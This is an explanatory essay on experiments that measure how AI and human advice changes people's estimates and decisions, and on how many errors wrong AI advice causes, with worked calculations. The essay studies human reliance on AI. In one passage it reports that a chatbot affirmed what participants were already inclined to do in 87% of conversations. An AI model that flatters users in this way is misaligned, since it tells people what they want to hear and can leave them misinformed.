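In the simplest version, with a single weight for everyone, each trial counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Suppose there are two trials, the original one (from £100 to £130, with advice of £160) and another (from £100 to £110, with advice of £102). The two ratios average 2.75. The regression gives (60 × 30 + 2 × 10) / (60² + 2²), or about 0.50, because the second trial hardly counts. Rebholz also lets the weight vary between people and tasks, but the method still takes the first estimate at face value.

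*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very near their first estimate or very far from it. In absolute terms, though, they moved further the more distant the advice was. A weight of 0.2 on advice £200 away moves an estimate by £40, which is more than the £30 that the bicycle buyer moved with a weight of 0.5. Very wrong advice can therefore add a lot to the error even when people give it little weight.

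People were especially likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was close to it, but such advice also made them more confident. That added confidence can cause errors that the judge-advisor design doesn't detect. Suppose a man thinks his rash is harmless, a chatbot agrees, and he does nothing. Without that reassurance, he would have gone to a pharmacist, who would have sent him to a doctor, so the advice caused his error. But in a judge-advisor experiment, his first and final answers would be the same, and the researcher would count the error as one that would have happened anyway.

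Some experimenters leave out advice that agrees with a participant's first answer. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants made yes-or-no decisions and saw a machine-learning model's advice only if it contradicted their first answer. In a pilot study with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. Omitting this advice saves time if the researcher only wants to know whether people switch immediately, but the experiment then can't test how reassurance affects people who would otherwise have kept checking.

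### Beliefs before and after an AI recommendation

AI systems often recommend an answer without giving a number, so the weight of advice can't be calculated. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested this kind of advice in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the DGP, or "data-generating process", is here how the AI arrives at its recommendations). They showed 160 photographs of faces to 377 people in the United States. For each photograph, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an "AI Assistant" recommend "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. The first and revised answers were equally likely to determine a $6 bonus, so participants had a reason to take the first one seriously.

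In 78.6% of the 60,252 pairs of answers, the probability didn't change. When the AI agreed with people who were already nearly certain, the average change was less than one percentage point. But when it contradicted people who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less, they raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. People who had leaned only slightly the other way from the AI moved by about 8 points.

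The size of a shift in judgment doesn't reliably show whether the decision changed. Kovach and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is on the right side of 50%. The average rise from 2.5% to 31.8% is large but stays below 50%. Someone who moves only 8 points, from 45% to 53%, crosses that line, which turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

Participants' second thoughts seem to explain few of the changes. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a recommendation, but only 1.9% of answers moved away from the AI's recommendation, while about 19.5% moved towards it. If second thoughts were equally likely to go in either direction, they would account for changes in about 4% of the pairs of answers. Participants also showed no clear sign of learning, since their first answers didn't become noticeably more accurate over the 160 rounds. Perhaps people learn less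 from a recommendation with only two possible values than from a distance in kilometres.

Under these conditions, the first answer is a fairly good stand-in for what participants would have decided without help. On that assumption, the recommendations reduced the error rate from 38.2% to 33.8%. The AI was wrong for 23.7% of the faces, so participants would have made fewer errors by following it every time. Its wrong recommendations also moved people's judgments, in the same pattern as its correct ones. Telling half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time made little difference to how they used its recommendations.

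## Do people heed a machine more or less than a person?

The weight people give to advice can depend on whether they think it came from a machine. The source effect is the change in influence when identical advice is labelled as coming from an algorithm instead of a person. If people give an estimate a weight of 0.45 when it is labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it is labelled as a person's, the source effect is 0.15. Psychologists call a positive source effect algorithm appreciation and a negative one algorithm aversion. They also use both terms more loosely, for preferring or avoiding an algorithm whose advice differs from a person's. This explains some of the apparent contradictions in their findings.

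### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured the source effect with a judge-advisor design. In one experiment, 202 people estimated someone's weight from a photograph, then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half were told that the number came from an algorithm that had processed earlier participants' estimates, and half that it was the average of those estimates. Logg and colleagues also tested the two labels on forecasts of songs' chart positions and on guesses about how much one stranger would like another.

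| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight from a photograph, with one other person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The result surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, who predicted on average that people would give more weight to the human advice.

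Participants may have had good reason to favour the algorithm, since it could have used more information than a stranger has. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues made this difference explicit by attributing the advice either to one person chosen at random from 314, or to an algorithm that used all 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. Logg and colleagues put the most accurate weights at 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm. People therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but underweighted it by more.

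Logg and colleagues gave the photograph and three forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals experienced in forecasting, most of whom worked for the US government. One question was whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. The public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either.

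### After people see an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would still rely on an algorithm after seeing how accurate it was. In their first study, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, some saw how accurate they were themselves, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

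Dietvorst and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,036 people, who ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The percentages below come from counts in two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model for student forecasts | Chose the model for airline forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 54% |
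| Their own results | 63% | 60% |
| The model's results | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model's results made many people less willing to rely on it, although it forecast more accurately than the humans in every study. In the larger airline study, the model's final forecasts were off by 4.3 ranks on average and the participants' by 8.3. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Confidence in the model consistently fell after people saw its results, but confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one of four studies. *Replication report resources* notes that Jung and Seiter (2021) repeated the airline study and found an effect of similar size.

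Part of the reason may be that people expected too much of the model. Participants in the airline study who had seen no results thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. But they also greatly overestimated themselves, expecting to get about 17 right when they got 2. Learning about their own mistakes did not make participants significantly more likely to choose the model.

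### Why both findings can hold

In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, most people who had not seen any results chose the model, which agrees with Logg and colleagues' finding. Logg and colleagues confirmed this by giving 403 people the airline task without feedback. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast, and 66% chose it over their own. Much of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be confidence in one's own judgment, which also leads people to discount advice from other people. Such confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model's results also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecasts.

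Feedback of this kind is probably rare for many chatbot users. Someone who asks about a tenancy dispute may not learn for months whether the answer was right. Even when people see errors, they don't always reject the machine's advice. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's arguments on logic problems after it had made mistakes.

Choosing an adviser also differs from weighing advice already received. Dietvorst and colleagues made participants commit to one forecaster for every forecast that counted, whereas people in a judge-advisor experiment can move part of the way toward each piece of advice. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people's stated preference for an adviser did not predict whether or how they used its advice. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences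 between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that feedback had seemed to have opposite effects in two kinds of forecasting task. They suggest this could be because researchers had asked people to choose between forecasts in one and to take advice in the other.

The choice of human adviser matters here too. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024), Fu and Hanaki had students estimate how much of a partly AI-generated news article a human had written. The students relied less on advice from other students than on advice from GPT-4 or from linguists. People who prefer a chatbot's advice to that of a stranger with no special knowledge may not prefer it to a solicitor's or a doctor's.

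With enough experience, people may stop caring whether advice comes from a person or a machine and still choose the wrong adviser. In five studies with 1,351 participants, *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* had people choose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they did not know, with advice from experienced players and from algorithms. People learned to prefer whichever adviser favoured the option that was better most of the time, often reversing their initial preference. But that option can be worse on average. For example, advice that gains £1 in nine cases out of ten and loses £20 in the tenth usually looks good but loses an average of £1.10 per case.

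### Averages over many experiments

The largest review is *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It tests the idea that people prefer an AI to a person if they think the AI is more capable and see no need for a response tailored to the individual. On this view, someone might prefer a machine's estimate of a journey time but a person's advice about a divorce. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by an average of *d* = 0.27 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.37), where *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Otherwise they favoured humans, with *d* = −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.50 means that about 69% of responses to the human are more favourable than the average response to the AI.

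These averages are a poor guide to any particular case. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* estimates that, with outliers excluded, 80% of new studies that met both conditions would find a *d* between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion where the theory predicts appreciation. Whether a task was analytical or emotional did not predict appreciation. The studies the supplement lists date from 2000 to 2022, and many concern robots, job interviews or self-driving cars, so they contain little about advice from modern chatbots.

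Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a slight overall aversion to AI among consumers (*d* = −0.21). It attributes much of the variation to context and to how researchers measure resistance, and describes attitudes as changing rapidly.

People's ratings of an AI's advice may not match whether they act on it. The American Marketing Association's summary *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to accept it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content, but people who had to decide generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision mattered less to them. That may be why it did not appear in Logg and colleagues' experiments, whose participants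 had little reason to care about a stranger's weight or a song's chart position. For someone who acted on a chatbot's medical advice, studies of people deciding about their own health are more relevant than studies of bystanders.

### Experiments with chatbots

Recent experiments suggest that people can think much more highly of a chatbot than of a human adviser and still make similar decisions after talking to either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and a control group decided without advice.

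People rated the chatbot as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations in each case. But the average donation was £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Each average is uncertain by about £4 in either direction, so the advice could still have changed donations by a few pounds.

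The chatbot and the human advisers gave different advice, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who gave it. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote 65. The chatbot affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. But when they did suggest an amount, it was almost the same, at £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for people. Maier and colleagues also asked the model the donation question by itself 20 times, and each time it gave the whole £97 to charity. A researcher who had tested only the model would have expected its advice to raise donations.

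Other experiments have found little difference between AI and human advisers when the human is an expert or the advice is identical. In forecasting tasks, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that people put a weight of 0.65 on advice from "enterprise AI" and 0.55 on advice from either "personal AI" or a human expert. The 95% interval for the human expert runs from 0.37 to 0.71, so the true weights may not differ. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who had given laypeople the same advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. People revised their beliefs in much the same way whichever label they saw.

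*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people found health advice more credible from nurses than from AI, but the content of the advice often mattered more than its source.

Some people may be more easily misled by an AI than others. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance from either an AI or humans. People with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse when the guidance came from an AI, while trust in humans made no difference for those guided by humans. This isn't enough to support the paper's suggestion that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people, because the experiment didn't randomly assign attitudes. People who like AI may differ in other ways that affect how well they judge faces.

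### What the source effect says about blame

The source effect shows whether the same wrong advice would have misled people as much if a person had given it. It does not show whether they would have erred without any advice. Suppose an experimenter gives some people wrong advice under an AI's label, gives others the same advice under a person's label, and gives a third group no advice. Call their error rates *E*(AI), *E*(person) and *E*(none). Then

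*E*(AI) − *E*(none) = [*E*(AI) − *E*(person)] + [*E*(person) − *E*(none)].

The left-hand side is the net share of errors that the AI's advice adds. The first bracket is the source effect, measured in errors, and the second is the harm the same advice would do if it came from a person. An experimenter can measure only the first bracket unless one group receives no advice. The table shows three invented examples, each with 100 people per group.

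| | Errors without advice | Errors with advice from "a person" | Errors with advice from "an AI" | Source effect | Errors added by the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice misleads equally from either source | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Advice influences nobody | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| People are averse to the AI | 20 | 50 | 35 | −15 | 15 |

If the source effect is zero, the AI's advice may have caused many errors or none. The advice can do harm even when people are averse to it, as in the last row. If wrong advice from a person doesn't lower the error rate, the second bracket can't be negative. A positive source effect is then a minimum for the errors the AI's advice adds.

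*Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) included a group that read no advice. The study's 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result, and higher reports earned more money. Before rolling, participants in the other groups read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people had written some of the texts, and the researchers generated the rest with GPT-J, an early language model, after training it on the human examples. The researchers told only some of the participants whether a person or the model had written their text.

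Encouragement to lie made people more dishonest than they were without advice, by about the same amount whether it came from a person or the AI. Telling people the source made no difference. Encouragement to be honest did not make them more honest. Because the rolls were private, the researchers could detect lying only in each group's pattern of reports, not in any one person's.

A company might defend its chatbot by comparing it with a human adviser. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she can ignore an eviction notice, and she ignores it. The company might show that tenants are just as ready to believe this from a housing adviser. That would suggest that coming from a machine gave the answer no special authority, but the tenant might still have responded to the notice if she had received no advice. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened if she had phoned a housing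 adviser, who might well have told her the truth.

A user's trust in a chatbot isn't enough to prove causation either, as the donations in Maier and colleagues' experiment illustrate.

### Errors from refusing good advice

Aversion to AI advice can lead to errors when the advice is right. Suppose 40 of 100 people would decide wrongly without advice, 15 would after correct advice from a person, and 25 would after the same advice from an AI. Aversion then accounts for a net 10 of the 25 errors. Compared with no advice, the AI's advice still prevented 15 more errors than it caused. If someone ignores the AI and makes the same mistake they would have made without advice, they might still have avoided it if the advice had come from a person.

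How much aversion costs depends on how much better the advice is than people's own judgment. If a share *f* of people adopt the advice and the rest rely on themselves, and if adopters and non-adopters are alike, then

error rate = *f* × (advice's error rate) + (1 − *f*) × (people's own error rate).

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, a forecast earned $1 if it was within five percentiles of the truth. The average bonuses over ten forecasts imply that the model missed this target 82.2% of the time and participants missed it 86.2% of the time. Seeing the model's results reduced the share of participants who chose it from 64% to 24%. By the formula, this 40-point fall raised the error rate by only about 1.6 percentage points, because the model's error rate was only 4 points lower than the participants'. If the gap had been 40 points, the same fall would have raised the error rate ten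 times as much. If the model had been less accurate than the participants, the fall would have lowered the error rate.

Ignoring advice also seems to have made the forecasts of Logg and colleagues' national security professionals less accurate. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's among people who received algorithmic advice, but about as accurate among those who received advice from people. Still, following advice that is good on average can make a particular forecast worse. One question was whether a North American or European government, or the EU, would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice was a probability of 12%, and the event happened on 29 December. Anyone who had started at 40% and moved towards the advice would have made a worse forecast.

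People can also miss out on good advice by never asking for it. *Algorithms in selection decisions*, by Rabinovitch, Budescu and Bereby Meyer, reports five online studies in which 1,077 people selected candidates using a test whose scores partly reflected irrelevant attributes, such as gender or race. Participants failed to correct for this on their own, and the paper's subtitle describes the algorithms that could have helped them as "effective, but unappreciated".

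*How do Humans Interact with Algorithms* used data from a randomized trial of algorithmic advice on prescription drug insurance. The study predicted which consumers' choices the advice would change most, and those consumers were less likely to seek it. An insurer that looked only at people who asked for the advice could therefore underestimate how much it would change everyone else's choices.

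## What randomized experiments with wrong advice show

An experimenter can count the errors that wrong advice causes by randomizing who has access to the AI and whether its answer to each question is right. This gives people's accuracy with right advice (*R*), with wrong advice (*W*) and with none (*N*), so the experimenter can separate the benefit of right advice (*R* − *N*) from the harm of wrong advice (*N* − *W*). The mammogram study had no unaided readings, so it gave only *R* − *W*. Randomizing the answers also keeps the wrong ones from falling mainly on the hard questions.

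### Three rates of right answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used this design. In their first study, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

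Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and gave the other 238 a chat window with GPT-4o beside each question. The chatbot followed hidden instructions and gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could consult it as much as they liked or not at all, and typed their own answers.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
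|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| AI that gave the right answer if asked | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| AI that gave the wrong answer if asked | 31.5% | 68.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when its answer was wrong. About half of its answers were wrong, but people with access got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for people without it. If people used a more or less reliable chatbot in the same way, access would improve their accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time, which is where the benefit (0.36 × 25.2) and the harm (0.64 × 14.3) are about equal.

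Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people whose chatbot had more wrong answers.

### Following wrong advice without being misled by it

The 14.3 points are the effect of having access to the chatbot, whether or not participants consulted it. On questions where it would have given a wrong answer, participants consulted it 52.8% of the time. When they did, they gave its wrong answer as their own 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. Some of these participants might have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot, so the 79.8% can't be taken as the share of consultations in which it caused an error.

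The control group shows that this is far too high. Take 100 attempts at a question on which the chatbot is wrong:

- People consult the chatbot in about 53 of them.
- They follow its wrong answer in about 42 (0.528 × 0.798 = 0.42).
- They answer wrongly in 68.5, but without the AI they would have answered wrongly in 54.2, so access adds 14.3 errors.

If people followed the wrong advice in 42 errors and it caused 14.3 of them, it caused about a third of the followed errors. The other two thirds would have happened anyway, because the planted answer was a mistake that many people make alone. For example, the advice did not cause the error of someone who read "10 cents" from the chatbot and wrote it down, if she would have written "10 cents" without asking.

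If the 14.3 extra errors all came from the 52.8 attempts in which people consulted the chatbot, consulting it raised their error rate in those attempts by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 percentage points. People were wrong in at least 79.8% of those attempts, so they would have been wrong in at least 53% of them without consulting it.

Both calculations assume that access to the chatbot affected answers only when people consulted it, which economists call an exclusion restriction. This assumption could fail if people who have a chatbot at hand think less carefully even when they don't use it. Some of the 14.3 extra errors would then come from questions people answered alone, and consulting would have added fewer than 27 points. It could also fail in the other direction, because a good explanation of one trick question might make people more careful on the next one. Consulting would then have done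 more harm than calculated.

Shaw and Nave's other two studies provide a partial check. Every participant could use the chatbot on six questions and worked alone on a seventh, placed at random. Those who consulted it at most once did about as well as participants overall did on the question without AI. In the third study, for example, they got 44.7% right, compared with 42.4%, when correct answers earned no reward. But participants chose how often to consult the chatbot. Those who rarely did may have been better at such questions, which could hide any slight carelessness that access caused.

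The estimate of one third also assumes monotonicity, meaning that the wrong advice never turned a would-be error into a right answer. But a poor explanation might prompt someone to check the arithmetic and avoid a mistake they would otherwise have made. Each such case would cancel out one advice-caused error in the total, so the true number of advice-caused errors would be higher than 14.3. People rejected the wrong answer in only about 11 of the 100 attempts. Even if the advice had prevented an error in all 11, it would have caused about 25 errors, or at most 59% of the followed ones. The estimate could also be too high, because someone confused by the chatbot may give a different wrong answer. The advice caused that error, but the person did not follow it.

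Comparing people who consult the AI with people who don't is a worse way to estimate the effect of consultation. In the third study's unrewarded group, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 26.8% of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong, and the rest got 41.9%. The 15-point gap reflects both the effect of the advice and differences between the people. In the second study, frequent users trusted AI more than the others did and said they got less enjoyment from demanding thinking.

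### When following falls but the harm does not

Showing that users follow wrong advice less often isn't enough to show that a company's warnings or training protect them, as Shaw and Nave's third study illustrates. They recruited 450 people online and randomly chose about half to receive a bonus of 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer. They also told this group after every question whether their answer was right.

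| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer after consulting the AI | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Right without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy lost to access to wrong answers | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

With reward and feedback, people were much less likely to follow wrong answers and made fewer errors. But there is no sign that access to wrong answers did less harm. The measured harm rose from 11.7 to 18.7 points, though this increase could easily be due to chance because each person answered only one question without AI. People who try harder get more questions right on their own, so wrong advice can change more right answers to wrong ones.

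### Agreement with advice that nobody saw

Researchers can find out more directly how many people would have made the AI's mistake on their own by having the AI produce its answer for everyone and hiding it from some of them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did this with 13 family doctors in Madrid. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the assistant ran without showing them.

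The wrong suggestions were the assistant's own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers. The doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. Taken at face value, these rates imply that about 70% of the doctors' agreement with visible wrong suggestions would have occurred even if the suggestions had been hidden.

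That percentage is very uncertain. The adjusted difference between the two groups was 17 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so showing the suggestions may have had no effect or may have produced most of the agreement. The assistant also had only the information that the doctor got from the patient. Asking mainly about the heart would have steered both the doctor and the assistant towards heart disease, which may be one reason they so often made the same mistake. Seeing the suggestions could also change what a doctor asked next, and therefore what the assistant suggested, so the wrong suggestions may have differed somewhat between the two groups.

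Overall, the assistant helped. The doctors listed up to three diagnoses, and the list included a correct one in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't. They had no reference books or search engine in either condition, so the comparison is with no help rather than ordinary practice. The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

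### When the alternative is no answer

So far, the unaided decision has been another answer to the same question. But a person without advice might not have answered at all.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could answer or decline to answer each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon or the vehicle a character drives in a comedy. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. In Study 1a, participants could query it live. In Study 1b, participants who asked for advice saw one of three answers the model had given earlier.

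In Study 1b, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with access to it. In Study 1a, the figures were 36% and 6%. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank and nonsensical answers as declining, but not hesitant guesses.

Study 3 added financial incentives. Some of its 843 participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

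| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When no money was at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of right answers fell by 17 points and the share of refusals by 30. A researcher who recorded only whether each answer was right would see the 17-point fall but miss most of the wrong answers the AI added.

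With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more right answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI. Under the payment rule, an average participant without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and one with AI about 36 cents.

In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as it does in many search engines. Without money at stake, refusals fell from 35% to 1%, and right answers from 27% to 7%. This experiment also provides a check on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that access to the AI affected people only when they consulted it. People in Study 3 consulted the AI on about 88% of the questions, and their share of right answers was 17 percentage points lower. Under that assumption, consulting the AI lowered the share by about 19 points,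 which is close to the 20-point fall in Study 4, where nobody could avoid the advice.

People's reluctance to say "I don't know" could have been sensible reliance on the AI, even though its advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out, but participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and someone who has had good answers from chatbots about films might reasonably trust this one. Advice can cause an error whether or not it was reasonable to follow.

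Whether declining counts as a right or wrong decision depends on its consequences. Suppose a man wonders whether he can stop taking a medicine. Without a chatbot, he would have been unsure, kept taking it and asked his doctor at the next appointment. The chatbot wrongly tells him that he can stop, and he does. If waiting would have been safe, his unaided decision was right and the chatbot caused the error, even though he never knew the answer. A judge-advisor experiment would make him guess before seeing the advice. If he guessed that stopping was fine, the researcher would treat that guess as his unaided decision, although he would never have acted on it, and would miss the error the chatbot caused.

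### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

A developer could respond by having the AI decline to answer some questions, but declining one question can change how people treat its answer to the next.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. About half of the participants, selected at random, saw only "No advice available" on two of the third to sixth decisions. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise when it judged its input to be useful, but its silences were actually random. The other group received advice every time. The last two decisions were the same for everyone, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to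 the option the AI recommended.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI occasionally gave no advice, self-rated experts became more willing to accept its later advice. Everyone else became slightly less willing. That decrease was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. The self-rated experts were the people who scored in the top 30% on a short questionnaire, so they were not necessarily good with money.

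The advice in this experiment was always sound, so the results don't show how many errors an AI prevents by staying silent. They do suggest a possible drawback, because if self-rated experts also become more willing to accept wrong advice, the AI could cause more errors on the questions it gets wrong while preventing errors on those it declines.

Accepting advice also often made no difference to whether the decision was right. Each decision had two good options. In the last two rounds, if a participant had already chosen one of them, the AI recommended the other, so a participant who switched went from one right decision to another.

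### Clinicians given wrong advice

Trick questions and film trivia are very different from decisions that can hurt people. Researchers have also given clinicians wrong advice about invented or past patients, whom a mistake could not harm.

An early example is Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), which tested predictions from diagnostic models, not advice from chatbots. Between April 2022 and January 2023, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

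According to HealthDay (2023), each clinician assessed two of the nine patients without AI, which gave a baseline in place of a separate group without AI. From that baseline, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model's predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a systematically biased model (Patient Safety Learning's summary, 2023). The second figure estimates *N* − *W*, the harm of wrong advice compared with none. Explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased model.

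The harm here was more than twice the benefit, whereas in Shaw and Nave's first study the benefit exceeded the harm. A difference in participants' skill could explain this, because people who are usually right without advice have little to gain from correct advice and a lot to lose from wrong advice.

Doctors trained in the weaknesses of chatbots can also do worse after wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For 22 randomly chosen doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 had error-free recommendations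 available. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. It would be larger still among doctors who read the recommendations, because the averages include some who did not.

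But the trial had no group without AI, so, like the mammogram study, it measured only *R* − *W*. It showed that the quality of the advice affected the diagnoses of doctors with AI training, but not how many of their wrong diagnoses they would have avoided without ChatGPT. Nor could it show whether the training helped, since every doctor had received it.

### Planted errors and real ones

The errors that deployed systems make differ from the ones researchers plant in how often they occur, which questions they occur on and what kind they are. All three affect how many mistakes people make because of the advice.

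The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first study was wrong about half the time, and the recommendations in one arm of Qazi and colleagues' trial were wrong in half the cases. If an AI is nearly always right, its users may stop checking, and each error could then mislead a larger share of them than in these experiments. But someone who uses the same tool every day may learn where it tends to fail, which nobody can do in seven questions. Sánchez notes that the AI in the mammogram study was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI rather than to a tool in actual use.

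Researchers who plant errors at random spread them evenly over easy and hard questions. A real system probably makes more of its errors on hard questions, where people are often wrong too. Wrong advice can only cause an error when the person would otherwise have been right. If only 10 of 100 people would get a question right alone, wrong advice can cause at most 10 errors, even if all 100 people follow it. In Shaw and Nave's first study, almost 46 of every 100 unaided answers were right, so wrong advice could cause up to that many errors per 100 answers. Sometimes an AI also fails on a question that people find easy. It could then cause up to 100 errors per 100 people, though they are also more likely to notice the mistake.

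An AI can also make a mistake that hardly anyone would make alone, such as inventing a court case. If a lawyer cites that case, the citation almost certainly came from the AI. But the lawyer might have lost the argument with a different bad citation, so tracing the mistake to the AI doesn't show whether the decision would otherwise have been right.

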